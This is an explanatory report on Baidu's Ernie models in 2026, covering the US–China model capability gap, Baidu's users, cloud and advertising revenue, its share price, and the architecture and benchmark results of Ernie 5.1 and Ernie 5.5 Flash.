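CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that investors valued Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, at $7 billion when it listed and at $65 billion by mid-July. The higher valuation would let Zhipu raise more by selling new shares, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai. The money from its January listing can hardly have paid for GLM-5, though, because training a model of that size takes months. It would have mattered more for GLM-5.1 and later models.

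The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token puts GLM-5's pre-training at roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion). Baidu used 2,016 Nvidia H800 chips for one of its previous models. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second in practice, that cluster would need about 98 days to pre-train GLM-5. This estimate leaves out failed runs, experiments and post-training, so a lab that wants to release a big model every few months needs several times as many chips.

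American export controls made advanced chips hard to get, and the Chinese labs responded partly by making their models more efficient. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025. Each token draws on a limited number of earlier tokens instead of all of them, which saves computation on long documents. Zhipu could use its rival's method because DeepSeek had published it.

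Zhipu also adapted GLM-5 to chips from Cambricon, a Chinese manufacturer. Caixin Global said this was for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. This work therefore shows that Chinese chips could serve GLM-5's users, but not that they could have trained the model.

### How close were the American models?

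Arena's scores give one measure of the gap. The table shows the leading American and Chinese models at four dates. The last column uses Arena's formula to estimate how often the American model would win when voters picked a winner:

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points | American wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | – | – | 278 | 83% |
| February 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
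| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Seed 2.0 preview (ByteDance) | 39 | 56% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking (Anthropic) | Ernie 5.1 (Baidu) | 29 | 54% |

The first and last rows come from a 14 May post by Arena (2026), and the others from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nearly all of the change happened before 2025. After that, the gap widened from 5 to 39 points, then narrowed to 29.

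Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", and put it at 2.7% in March. That percentage means little, because Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any of its predictions, and the gap would then be about 1.6%. The predicted votes are a better guide. The American model is predicted to win 56 in 100, which is a modest but real advantage.

Stanford HAI also wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. Arena wrote in May that the United States had never lost first place, which contradicts Stanford HAI's account, at least for text. The February 2025 figures support Arena's account, since DeepSeek-R1 was still five points behind, although so small a gap was effectively a tie.

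The Chinese labs were two to four months behind, judging by the age of the American models that theirs equalled. Ernie 5.0 was level with GPT-5.1 (High) in January, about two months after that model joined the ranking. Arena described GLM-5 as level with GPT-5.1 (High) and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were then about three and four months old, respectively. In programming, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 after two months.

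Ranking models by visitors' votes probably makes the Chinese labs look stronger than they are, because many visitors' questions are too easy to separate strong models and a company can tune its model to voters' tastes. Harder tests with right and wrong answers show a longer lag.

### Why did American government testers find a lag of eight months?

CAISI (2026) published its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It used nine tests covering cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Six of them show where the model did well and badly:

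| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
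| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing, item response theory. It gives each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and chooses them to fit the results as closely as possible:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models that were not all given the same tests, which a simple average can't do fairly.

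CAISI then rated overall ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, these scores imply that Opus would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

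In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's table helps explain the difference. V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the three well-known public tests at the top of the table, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, for which DeepSeek had not reported results.

One explanation is that the model had learned too much from public tests. Their questions circulate online and can get into the training data, and developers know which results the press will compare. PortBench is not public, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used, so a developer can't easily prepare a model for them. Another explanation is that the public tests have become too easy. When GPT-5.5 scores 100% in mathematics, the test can't measure how much better it might do on harder problems. Both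 explanations are probably partly true.

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, but it took steps to make the comparison fair. It chose the tests before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA Diamond. However, it gave cybersecurity and abstract reasoning as much weight as mathematics, and giving mathematics more weight would have produced a shorter lag.

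CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. For work that did not need the best model, price could therefore matter more than a lag of eight months.

CAISI's next major test of a Chinese model showed a shorter lag. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But this is weak evidence that the gap was closing, because the Chinese models had hardly improved on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 43.8% given the margin of error, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

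### Kimi K3 and the gap in late 2026

The argument intensified on 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat every American model in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

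Other observers disagreed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six. He suspected that Moonshot had trained it partly on the answers of American models, and noted that its test scores came from its slowest and most expensive setting. British and American government testers found it well below the newest models at cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By October, it had slipped to 19th for text, according to HelloGitHub's *October 2026 LM Ranking* (2026).

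Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly three to six months in the second half of 2026. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, used the same range in a letter to the US Commerce Department in August. The lag was probably shorter for building websites and longer for finding and exploiting security flaws.

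## Did the release win Baidu users, customers and investors?

In January 2026, Baidu's AI assistant passed 200 million monthly users, and Baidu's shares hit a four-year high when the company released Ernie 5.0. By November, its search app had about 50 million fewer users than in the first quarter, and its shares had lost more than half their value. Cloud revenue had nearly doubled in a year, but the fastest growth came from renting out AI chips, which doesn't depend on how good Ernie is.

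### Who were the 200 million users?

The Wall Street Journal reported the figure on 20 January, two days before the release. The newspaper cited people familiar with internal matters, according to Hwang, a reporter at the South Korean site DigitalToday. A monthly active user is someone who uses a service at least once in a month.

The 200 million figure covers people who use Ernie Assistant in Baidu's main search app and its PC version, not people who installed a separate chatbot. The naming is confusing here too, since KrASIA's *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* attributes the same figure to Ernie Bot. The assistant answers questions, makes pictures and videos, and connects to services such as Meituan, JD.com and Trip.com, so people can order food or book a flight in the search app.

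A monthly count is more informative than the totals Baidu used to announce, which reached 430 million by November 2024 (Fortune, 2025). But it still counts someone who tried the assistant once in January the same as someone who used it every day. Some of these people may also not have been using Ernie, since Hwang noted that they could choose among several models, including DeepSeek.

The assistant had reached 200 million users before 22 January, so the release can't have produced that number. The preview may have attracted some of them, but the figure mostly reflects the size of Baidu's search business. The search app had 655 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, so the assistant reached up to three in ten of them.

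### Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao

Companies count users over different periods, which makes their chatbots hard to rank:

| Service | Users | When | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Assistant (Baidu) | Over 200 million a month | January 2026 | An assistant inside Baidu's search products |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Over 100 million a day | End of 2025 | A chatbot |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Over 100 million a month | About the end of 2025 | A chatbot |
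| Doubao (ByteDance) | 419 million a month | September 2026 | The chatbot app |
| Baidu App | 604 million a month | September 2026 | Everyone who used the search app |

On these figures, Ernie Assistant had about twice as many monthly users as Qwen at the start of the year. Doubao was probably ahead of both in regular use. It had 155 million weekly users in early December and more than 100 million daily users by the end of the month, so the average weekly user opened it four or five days a week. There is no comparable daily figure for Ernie Assistant.

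The September figures come from 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, which took the Doubao figure from the research company QuestMobile. QuestMobile ranked Doubao first among apps built around AI, followed by Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao. Baidu's Dazi, an agent for office work, came tenth. The ranking understates Baidu's reach because it excludes assistants inside search apps, but it does show how few people chose to install an AI app from Baidu when they had alternatives.

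Baidu's search app fell from 655 million monthly users in the first quarter of the year to 644 million in the second and 604 million in September. A year earlier it had 708 million, according to *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 中国商报. Dow Jones reported in November that Ernie Bot's popularity had also fallen in recent quarters (*Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver*, Morningstar, 2026).

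The app might have lost even more people without Ernie 5.0. But any new users the release brought in were too few to stop the decline.

### What did business customers buy?

Companies used the finished model through Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform. Zheng gave no new price when reporting the launch, so the preview's rates are the best guide to what companies paid.

Baidu had professional customers in mind. Zheng reported that 835 experts in academic subjects and industries such as finance, healthcare and energy had advised on the model's development. In one demonstration, the model used the style of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* to write an asset restructuring plan for the Grand View Garden, the family estate in the book.

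The most direct evidence of demand for models on Qianfan came in November. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reported that revenue from outside customers' use of tokens was 1,159% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, or about 12.6 times the earlier level. The amount may still be small, since the growth rate doesn't show how much revenue there was to begin with. Qianfan also sells access to other companies' models, so some of the growth may have come from Baidu's rivals.

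Baidu moved further in that direction in November by opening Ciyuansuo, a marketplace for AI models. More than 100 suppliers applied to join on the first day, and more than 1,000 new customers connected to it. A marketplace can earn Baidu money even when customers choose another company's model.

The larger business is what Baidu calls AI cloud infrastructure, which combines computing power and model services for companies. Its revenue was 8.2 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 94% from a year earlier. Growth was 33% in the third quarter of 2025, before the release, and 50% in the second quarter of 2026. The details point mainly to demand for chips as the cause, though the timing would also fit a boost from Ernie 5.0.

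Baidu's GPU cloud business, which rents out AI chips, grew by 283% in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026), and by 191% in the third. Baidu said on its results call that its three largest GPU cloud customers had all renewed on multi-year contracts this year, one for six times as long as before. The renewals are good evidence of lasting demand for computing power, but not of demand for Ernie, because customers can use the chips to train or run any model.

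Baidu's AI applications are a closer test because they offer the company's AI to paying users. They include its document library Wenku, its online storage service and its software for creating digital presenters. Their revenue was 2.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, the same as a year earlier, even though the share of Wenku and storage users who used AI features each day rose by 60.7%.

### Why did profit fall while the cloud grew?

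Cloud revenue replaced advertising revenue almost one for one, but it is much less profitable. The table gives the results in billions of yuan. Every row except the first leaves out iQiyi, Baidu's video-streaming business:

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 31.2 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| Advertising | 15.3 | about 13.1 | 11.9 |
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | about 7.3 | 8.2 |
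| Gross margin | 47.3% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| Operating profit | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Capital spending | 3.4 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

(The approximate figures follow from the growth rates Baidu reported. Operating profit leaves out share-based pay and some other non-cash costs.)

科技发展速览's *百度第二季度营收313亿元同比降4%，AI业务连续两季过半* (2026) puts Baidu's total revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at 31.3 billion yuan, 2% less than in the first quarter, which implies first-quarter revenue of about 32 billion yuan. So revenue fell slightly in each quarter after the release.

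Baidu's advertising revenue was already falling before Ernie 5.0. It fell 18% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu posts record revenue decline as ad business falters* (2025). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Baidu's AI Bet Burns Cash as Q2 2026 Results Fall Far Short* (2026) reports a 19% decline in the second quarter of 2026. The decline was 22% in the third quarter. Revenue from newer formats that use AI, such as advertising through agents and digital presenters, also fell that quarter, down 15% from a year earlier to 2.4 billion yuan.

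Showing one more search advertisement costs Baidu almost nothing, and 快马财媒 put the gross margin on search advertising at more than 70%. But for each extra cloud customer, Baidu has to buy chips, equip data centres and pay for electricity. Over the year to the third quarter, advertising revenue fell by 3.4 billion yuan and cloud revenue rose by 4 billion. Revenue without iQiyi grew slightly, but costs rose from 13 billion to 15.1 billion yuan, so gross profit fell from about 11.7 billion to 9.9 billion.

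Operating profit fell by more than half between the second and third quarters, partly because the margin was lower and Baidu set aside more money for bills that customers may not pay.

The spending on computing power also used up cash. Baidu's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by 8.3 billion yuan in the second quarter and 4.7 billion in the third. Its bank loans roughly doubled, from 25.8 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 51 billion in September 2026. Baidu can afford this for some time, since it held 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments.

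### What lifted the shares in January?

On the day of the release, Baidu's share price rose to its highest level in four years, adding about $1.67 billion to the company's value. The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it* attributed the rise to the model. The gain was only a little under HK$5 a share, or 3%, based on the roughly 2.7 billion shares implied by Baidu's price and market value in November.

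Baidu's Hong Kong shares had been rising for weeks before the release. They climbed 22%, from about HK$131 at the end of 2025 to a peak of HK$160.50 on 23 January, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's market value. Only about a sixth of that gain came on release day.

Kunlunxin, the Baidu subsidiary that designs its AI chips, may well explain part of the rest. It applied confidentially on 1 January to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A separate listing would give Kunlunxin its own market price, which could lead investors to value Baidu's stake more highly. The listings of Zhipu and MiniMax the same month had also drawn attention to Chinese AI companies, and China Daily carried a report that Baidu might upgrade its own Hong Kong listing.

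By 22 January, investors had had three weeks to react to Kunlunxin's application, so it is unlikely to explain that day's jump. The model is a better explanation, perhaps together with the news of 200 million users two days earlier. The application was probably more important for the other five sixths of the rise, though Ernie's place on LMArena a week before the release may have contributed. Share prices alone are not enough to separate these effects more exactly.

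### Kunlunxin and the fall in Baidu's shares

The peak came the day after the release:

| Date in 2026 | Share price in Hong Kong | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | HK$160.50 | Release of Ernie 5.0 |
| 29 June | HK$102.70 (early trading) | Report of Kunlunxin's target valuation |
| 1 September | HK$93.70 | Upgrade of the Hong Kong listing |
| 17 November | HK$70.90 | Third-quarter results |

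In late June, The Information reported that Kunlunxin was aiming for a valuation of $50 billion, though Reuters could not immediately confirm the figure (The Straits Times, *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO*, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). Baidu's shares opened 4% higher, valuing the whole company at about $36 billion. Baidu planned to keep Kunlunxin as a subsidiary. If it kept just over half, its stake would be worth about $25 billion at the target valuation, leaving only about $11 billion of Baidu's market value for its search, cloud and driverless taxi businesses and its large cash holdings.

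Investors therefore seem to have doubted either the target or the rest of Baidu. They had reason to doubt the target because Kunlunxin had reportedly asked investors to buy its chips as well as its shares. The chips had to be worth three to seven times as much as the shares, so an investor buying $10 million of stock would also have to order $30 million to $70 million of chips. These orders would raise Kunlunxin's sales but make its share price harder to interpret, since a buyer might overpay for shares to get scarce chips.

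The Hong Kong market was favourable for share sales. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* that companies raised nearly $44 billion by selling shares there in the first half of 2026. In November, Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, was still on course to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

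Baidu made its Hong Kong listing a primary one on 1 September, giving it the same standing as its Nasdaq listing. Companies often do this to attract investors from mainland China. The shares fell 2.6% on the first day, Yicai Global reported in *Baidu’s Shares Slide in Hong Kong on Dual-Primary Listing Debut*.

After the third-quarter results, the shares fell another 5.8% to HK$70.90, 56% below the January peak. Baidu's market value was then about $25 billion, although it held about $41 billion in cash and investments. Bank loans explain less than $8 billion of the difference. Investors evidently expected Baidu to spend much of the money without earning it back, or doubted that they would ever receive it. Baidu had bought back $373 million of its shares during the year and said it expected to announce its first dividend by the end of December.

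The fall had several causes. Dow Jones mentioned weak sentiment towards technology shares generally, and Deutsche Bank had warned that the move to cloud services could reduce margins. Reuters also reported that by November, despite the January release, some investors thought Baidu had fallen behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, partly because it had not made major upgrades to Ernie.

### Does Baidu's search app matter more than Ernie's rank?

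Baidu could put its assistant in front of people who were already searching, while ByteDance and Alibaba had to persuade people to open a new app. KrASIA described this approach as a lesson from the previous two years, when newcomers such as Kimi won attention through heavy marketing and DeepSeek then disrupted the competition.

A small lead on LMArena would also be hard to notice in a search app, where a person looking up a train time or a symptom may care more about speed. Baidu built a separate fast reasoning model for search, which it presented in November 2026. It had already shown in 2025 that it would use DeepSeek's R1 when that suited its search engine.

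This argument is weakened by the app's shrinking audience, because being the default matters less if fewer people start with a search box. Baidu App had 104 million fewer monthly users in September 2026 than a year earlier, even though the assistant was now part of it. 快马财媒 argued that younger people were taking their questions to Doubao, Yuanbao or the social network Xiaohongshu instead.

AI answers can also reduce Baidu's advertising revenue when people keep using its search, because someone who finds the answer at the top of the page has less reason to click on a paid link below it. 财新网's *百度二季度收入同比降4% AI搜索持续拖累广告业务* (2026) attributed a continuing drag on advertising to AI search. Baidu partly agreed, saying it had put user experience ahead of short-term revenue, but it also blamed the economy and stronger competition.

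A rough calculation suggests that advertising revenue fell more because the app lost users than because each user brought in less. Advertising revenue per monthly user of the app fell 9%, from 21.6 yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 19.7 yuan a year later, while the number of users fell 15%. Together, these account for the 22% drop in advertising revenue, though the split is approximate because Baidu also sells advertisements outside the app. AI answers can explain at most part of the 9% fall, because a weak economy would also reduce revenue per user.

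A better model might not have kept people in the app. Ernie 5.0 led the Chinese models on LMArena for about a month, but the app still lost users in the following quarters. People may choose Doubao for its voice or design, or because their friends use it.

Ernie's rank matters more in the cloud business, where developers on Qianfan can compare models directly on price and quality and easily switch to a rival's. If Ernie falls behind, Baidu can still rent out chips and host other companies' models, but it has less of its own to sell. Baidu's chief financial officer acknowledged the problem in August, when he promised to bring Ernie back into the top tier.

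## Did Baidu keep its place among Chinese model makers?

Baidu remained one of the main Chinese model makers in 2026, but it led only for short periods. Ernie 5.1 regained first place among Chinese models on Arena's text ranking at the end of April. Arena added no new Ernie model to any ranking between 8 May and late October, and by August several rivals had moved ahead. In November, Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash, a much smaller open-weight model that performs well for its size.

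Each new model was smaller and cheaper than the last:

| | Ernie 5.0 | Ernie 5.1 | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | 22 January | 9 May | 11 November |
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | About 800 billion | 280 billion |
| Active parameters | Under 72 billion | Under about 36 billion | 14 billion |
| Origin | New training run | Cut out of Ernie 5.0 | New training run |
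| Weights | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $0.85 / $3.40 (preview) | $0.59 / $2.65 | $0.29 / $1.14 |
| Request with 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens | 1.2 cents | 0.9 cents | 0.4 cents |

The Ernie 5.1 prices come from LLM Reference, a directory of models. The 5.5 Flash prices are Baidu's peak rates of 2 and 8 yuan, as reported in 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*, converted at about 7 yuan to the dollar. Baidu charges half as much off-peak.

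### How did Baidu make Ernie 5.1?

Baidu used elastic training to cut Ernie 5.1 out of Ernie 5.0. CnTechPost, reporting Baidu's announcement, wrote that Baidu extracted the best sub-structures of the larger model. The Decoder called the new model "distilled", which usually means that a small model learned to imitate a large one. The models' relative sizes fit CnTechPost's account better. Ernie 5.1 has about a third of Ernie 5.0's total parameters and half of its active ones, close to the 35.8% of total and 53.7% of active parameters in the model from Baidu's earlier trial.

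Baidu also said that pre-training Ernie 5.1 cost about 6% as much as pre-training comparable models. That is plausible only if the figure leaves out the cost of training Ernie 5.0. If a comparable model has 36 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens, 6% of that compute would cover 1.8 trillion tokens, which could be enough to adapt an already trained model. But Ernie 5.0 has up to twice as many active parameters, so training it took up to twice as much compute per token. Baidu saved money on Ernie 5.1 by building on Ernie 5.0, so a company starting from nothing could not train a similar model for 6% of the usual cost.

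Post-training changed more. The Decoder describes a four-stage process in which Baidu trained specialised models for programming, logic and agent tasks, so that progress in one skill would not damage another. Baidu also made its reinforcement learning "fully asynchronous", according to There's AI For That's *ERNIE 5.1*. This means the machines that write answers and those that update the model don't wait for each other. Long answers therefore don't hold up training as they did for Ernie 5.0, but the model learns from answers that slightly older versions of it wrote.

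Ernie 5.0 was unusual in handling text, images, video and sound in one model, but Ernie 5.1 seems to have lost much of that ability. LLM Reference lists Ernie 5.1 as a language model and advises against using it for images or documents, so customers who wanted one model for all four had little reason to switch from Ernie 5.0.

### Did Ernie 5.1 lead the Chinese models again?

Baidu kept its place for a while. A preview of Ernie 5.1 joined Arena's text ranking on 29 April in 13th place, and Baidu announced that it was first among Chinese models. Arena's own comparison of American and Chinese models in mid-May also put Ernie 5.1 first among Chinese models, 29 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking.

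Claude Opus 4.6 had about 1,501 points in March and 1,505 in late August, so with that gap Ernie 5.1 probably had between 1,472 and 1,476. Ernie 5.0 had 1,452 in March. A gain of 20 to 24 points means that visitors would prefer the new model in about 53 of 100 decisive votes. The improvement is small, but it is a good result for a model a third the size of Ernie 5.0.

As in January, the votes were for a test version. Arena added the finished Ernie 5.1 on 8 May to its search ranking, where models look things up on the web before answering, but its changelog has no separate entry for that version in the text ranking. LLM Reference lists Ernie 5.1 as fourth in the world and first among Chinese models in the search ranking, which may be more useful to Baidu, as a search company, than its text result.

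The lead in text lasted at least two weeks and at most about eleven. Arena added a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max on 14 May and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and either may have passed Ernie. Moonshot's Kimi K3 surely did after its release on 16 July. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported the text ranking for the last week of August:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1,508 |
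| 10 | Kimi K3 Max (Moonshot AI) | 1,489 |
| 17 | GLM-5.3 Max (Zhipu AI) | 1,482 |
| 20 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 1,479 |
| 28 | Qwen3.7-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | 1,474 |
| 30 | GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu AI) | 1,473 |

These were the only Chinese models that IT之家 named, so Ernie 5.1 had probably fallen below 30th place. Scores in this part of the ranking were so close that a difference of a few points could move a model down ten places, so it need not have become much worse relative to its rivals. If Ernie 5.1 had 1,472 points, Kimi K3 would beat it in only about 52 of 100 decisive votes.

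Baidu lost more places the longer it went without a new model. Between Ernie 5.1's arrival and 26 October, Arena added several new generations of models from each of Baidu's main rivals. For example, Moonshot went from Kimi K2.7 Code to K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu went from GLM-5.2 to 5.3.

### What did Baidu concede in August?

On Baidu's second-quarter earnings call in August 2026, management said Ernie would return to the top tier of the industry, implying that it had dropped out. Baidu had led Chinese text models on Arena only three months earlier, so management was presumably not judging Ernie by Arena votes alone.

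Baidu's management argued that the company would recover by continuing to invest in model development. TechNode pointed out that this recovery was still a target Baidu had not met. Spending alone was weak support for management's promise, since Alibaba and ByteDance could also spend heavily.

A change of leadership may have mattered more. In July, Baidu hired Sun Tianxiang, a researcher born in 1997, to run its foundation model department, according to 雷峰网's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026). At Fudan University, Sun had led the work on MOSS, one of China's first open ChatGPT-style models. Sun first appeared publicly for Baidu at its annual showcase on 12 November, presenting Ernie 5.5 Flash. Some of the work on that model had probably begun before Sun arrived, since four months is a short time to design and train a new model.

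### How does Ernie 5.5 Flash save memory?

On 5 November, Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, the pre-trained version of the model, for developers who want to train it further. On 11 November, it released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, which has also been post-trained so that it can answer questions and carry out tasks.

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports that the model was trained from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, so it was not derived from Ernie 5.0. Baidu had not given an exact token count for Ernie 5.0. The new model has 14 billion active parameters, so the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training compute at about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 40% of the estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit on four graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 30 for Ernie 5.0.

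Much of the design is meant for agents, which may read hundreds of thousands of tokens in one job. A model normally stores a record of every earlier token in every layer for later tokens to use. This record, called the key-value cache, can take up a lot of memory in a long conversation.

Ernie 5.5 Flash has 43 layers, and Baidu gave them two different ways of looking back:

- In 37 layers, the model compresses every 128 tokens into one record. It keeps only a short stretch of recent tokens in full. These layers retain the gist of a long text but lose detail.
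- In the other six, it keeps a record of every token. A small program called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the layer uses only those with the highest scores.

At the model's maximum context of 1,048,576 tokens, each compressed layer needs 8,192 records plus the recent ones, and each full layer needs 1,048,576. The total is about 6.6 million records, compared with 45 million if all 43 layers kept everything. The memory saved won't match this ratio exactly, because the two kinds of layer have records of different sizes.

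In Baidu's own comparisons, a few layers with complete records worked better than using the same memory for, say, many layers that compress the text only four times. The indexer follows DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Zhipu had also used in GLM-5.

### Several routers and a built-in guesser

Baidu also changed how the model selects experts. It found that a single router's scores poorly predicted how useful each expert would be, especially in the middle and deeper layers. Routing mistakes are also hard to correct during training, because an expert that isn't selected for a token gets no training signal from it.

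The new model therefore has several routers that score the experts jointly. It can select an expert that one router scores very highly or that several score fairly highly. Each token still uses ten of 512 experts, plus one that is always active, so the additional routers don't increase the experts' computation. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) adds that the experts work on a compressed version of each token, which roughly halves both their computation and the data chips must exchange.

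A third change, called ECHO, speeds up text generation. The model's last layer predicts the next token and then several more. The whole model checks these extra predictions together and keeps the correct ones, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one. Baidu reuses the last layer for this instead of adding a separate module, as other models often do.

Baidu says the speed is more than 200 tokens per second for a single user. 钛媒体 measured nearly 350 when the model built an interactive web page, which took about 46,000 tokens and 137 seconds. That total may include tokens the model read, in which case it wrote more slowly than that.

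Some of the speed on Baidu's own chips came from ERNIE Evolve, an automated research system that Baidu announced on 9 November. 雷峰网 reported that the system spent about 168 hours searching for ways to run the model faster on Kunlun P800 chips and reached 6.2 times the original speed. The gain is hard to interpret without knowing how well engineers had tuned the software beforehand, but it does show that Baidu can serve this model on chips of its own design.

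### How did it compare with DeepSeek and other rivals?

Baidu first compared the base model with three others of similar size: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3 preview and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. By Baidu's figures, Ernie led on general exam questions, with 93.3 on MMLU and 78.4 on MMLU-Pro. It also beat DeepSeek on two sets of short programming tasks, but ChinaTechNews noted it was slightly behind DeepSeek on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. That had been Ernie 5.0's greatest strength, and Baidu seems to have given up the advantage to make a model with about an eighth of the parameters.

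The comparison for the finished preview has harder and more practical tests. Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026) reproduced 13 of the 20 from Baidu's model card, and these nine give a fair picture:

| Test | Kind of task | Ernie 5.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Hy4 (Tencent) | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 46.5 | 42.3 / 40.9 | 44.4 / 42.4 | 41.8 / 38.8 |
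| DeepSWE v1.1 | Programming | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 66.9 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Programming | 64.8 | 68.1 / 62.7 | 65.8 | 58.0 / 58.8 |
| AutomationBench | Office work | 61.9 | 60.5 / 57.2 | 56.2 / 55.2 | 48.2 / 50.7 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Office work | 64.2 | 69.8 / 43.9 | 77.6 / 75.0 | 56.6 / 59.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Office work | 67.9 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 87.4 | 80.3 | 91.8 | 77.8 |
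| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Reasoning | 46.4 | 44.0 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Long documents | 79.0 | 82.7 / 80.7 | 80.0 | 79.7 / 78.0 |

(Where a cell has two figures, the second appears to be Baidu's own measurement of the rival.)

Ernie beat DeepSeek's model on nine of the 13 tests and lost on two. The results on the other two depend on which DeepSeek figure one uses. On APEX-Agents, the DeepSeek figures differ by almost 26 points, which moves Ernie between second and third place. Because the test set-up can change a score that much, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

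Tencent's Hy4 was the stronger opponent and beat Ernie on eight of the 13 tests. Ernie beat GLM-5.3 on 12, and the result on the other, which covers long documents, depends on the figure used. That is impressive because GLM-5.3 is Zhipu's larger model and ranked 17th in the world for text in August. But Baidu chose the tests and ran Ernie on them itself.

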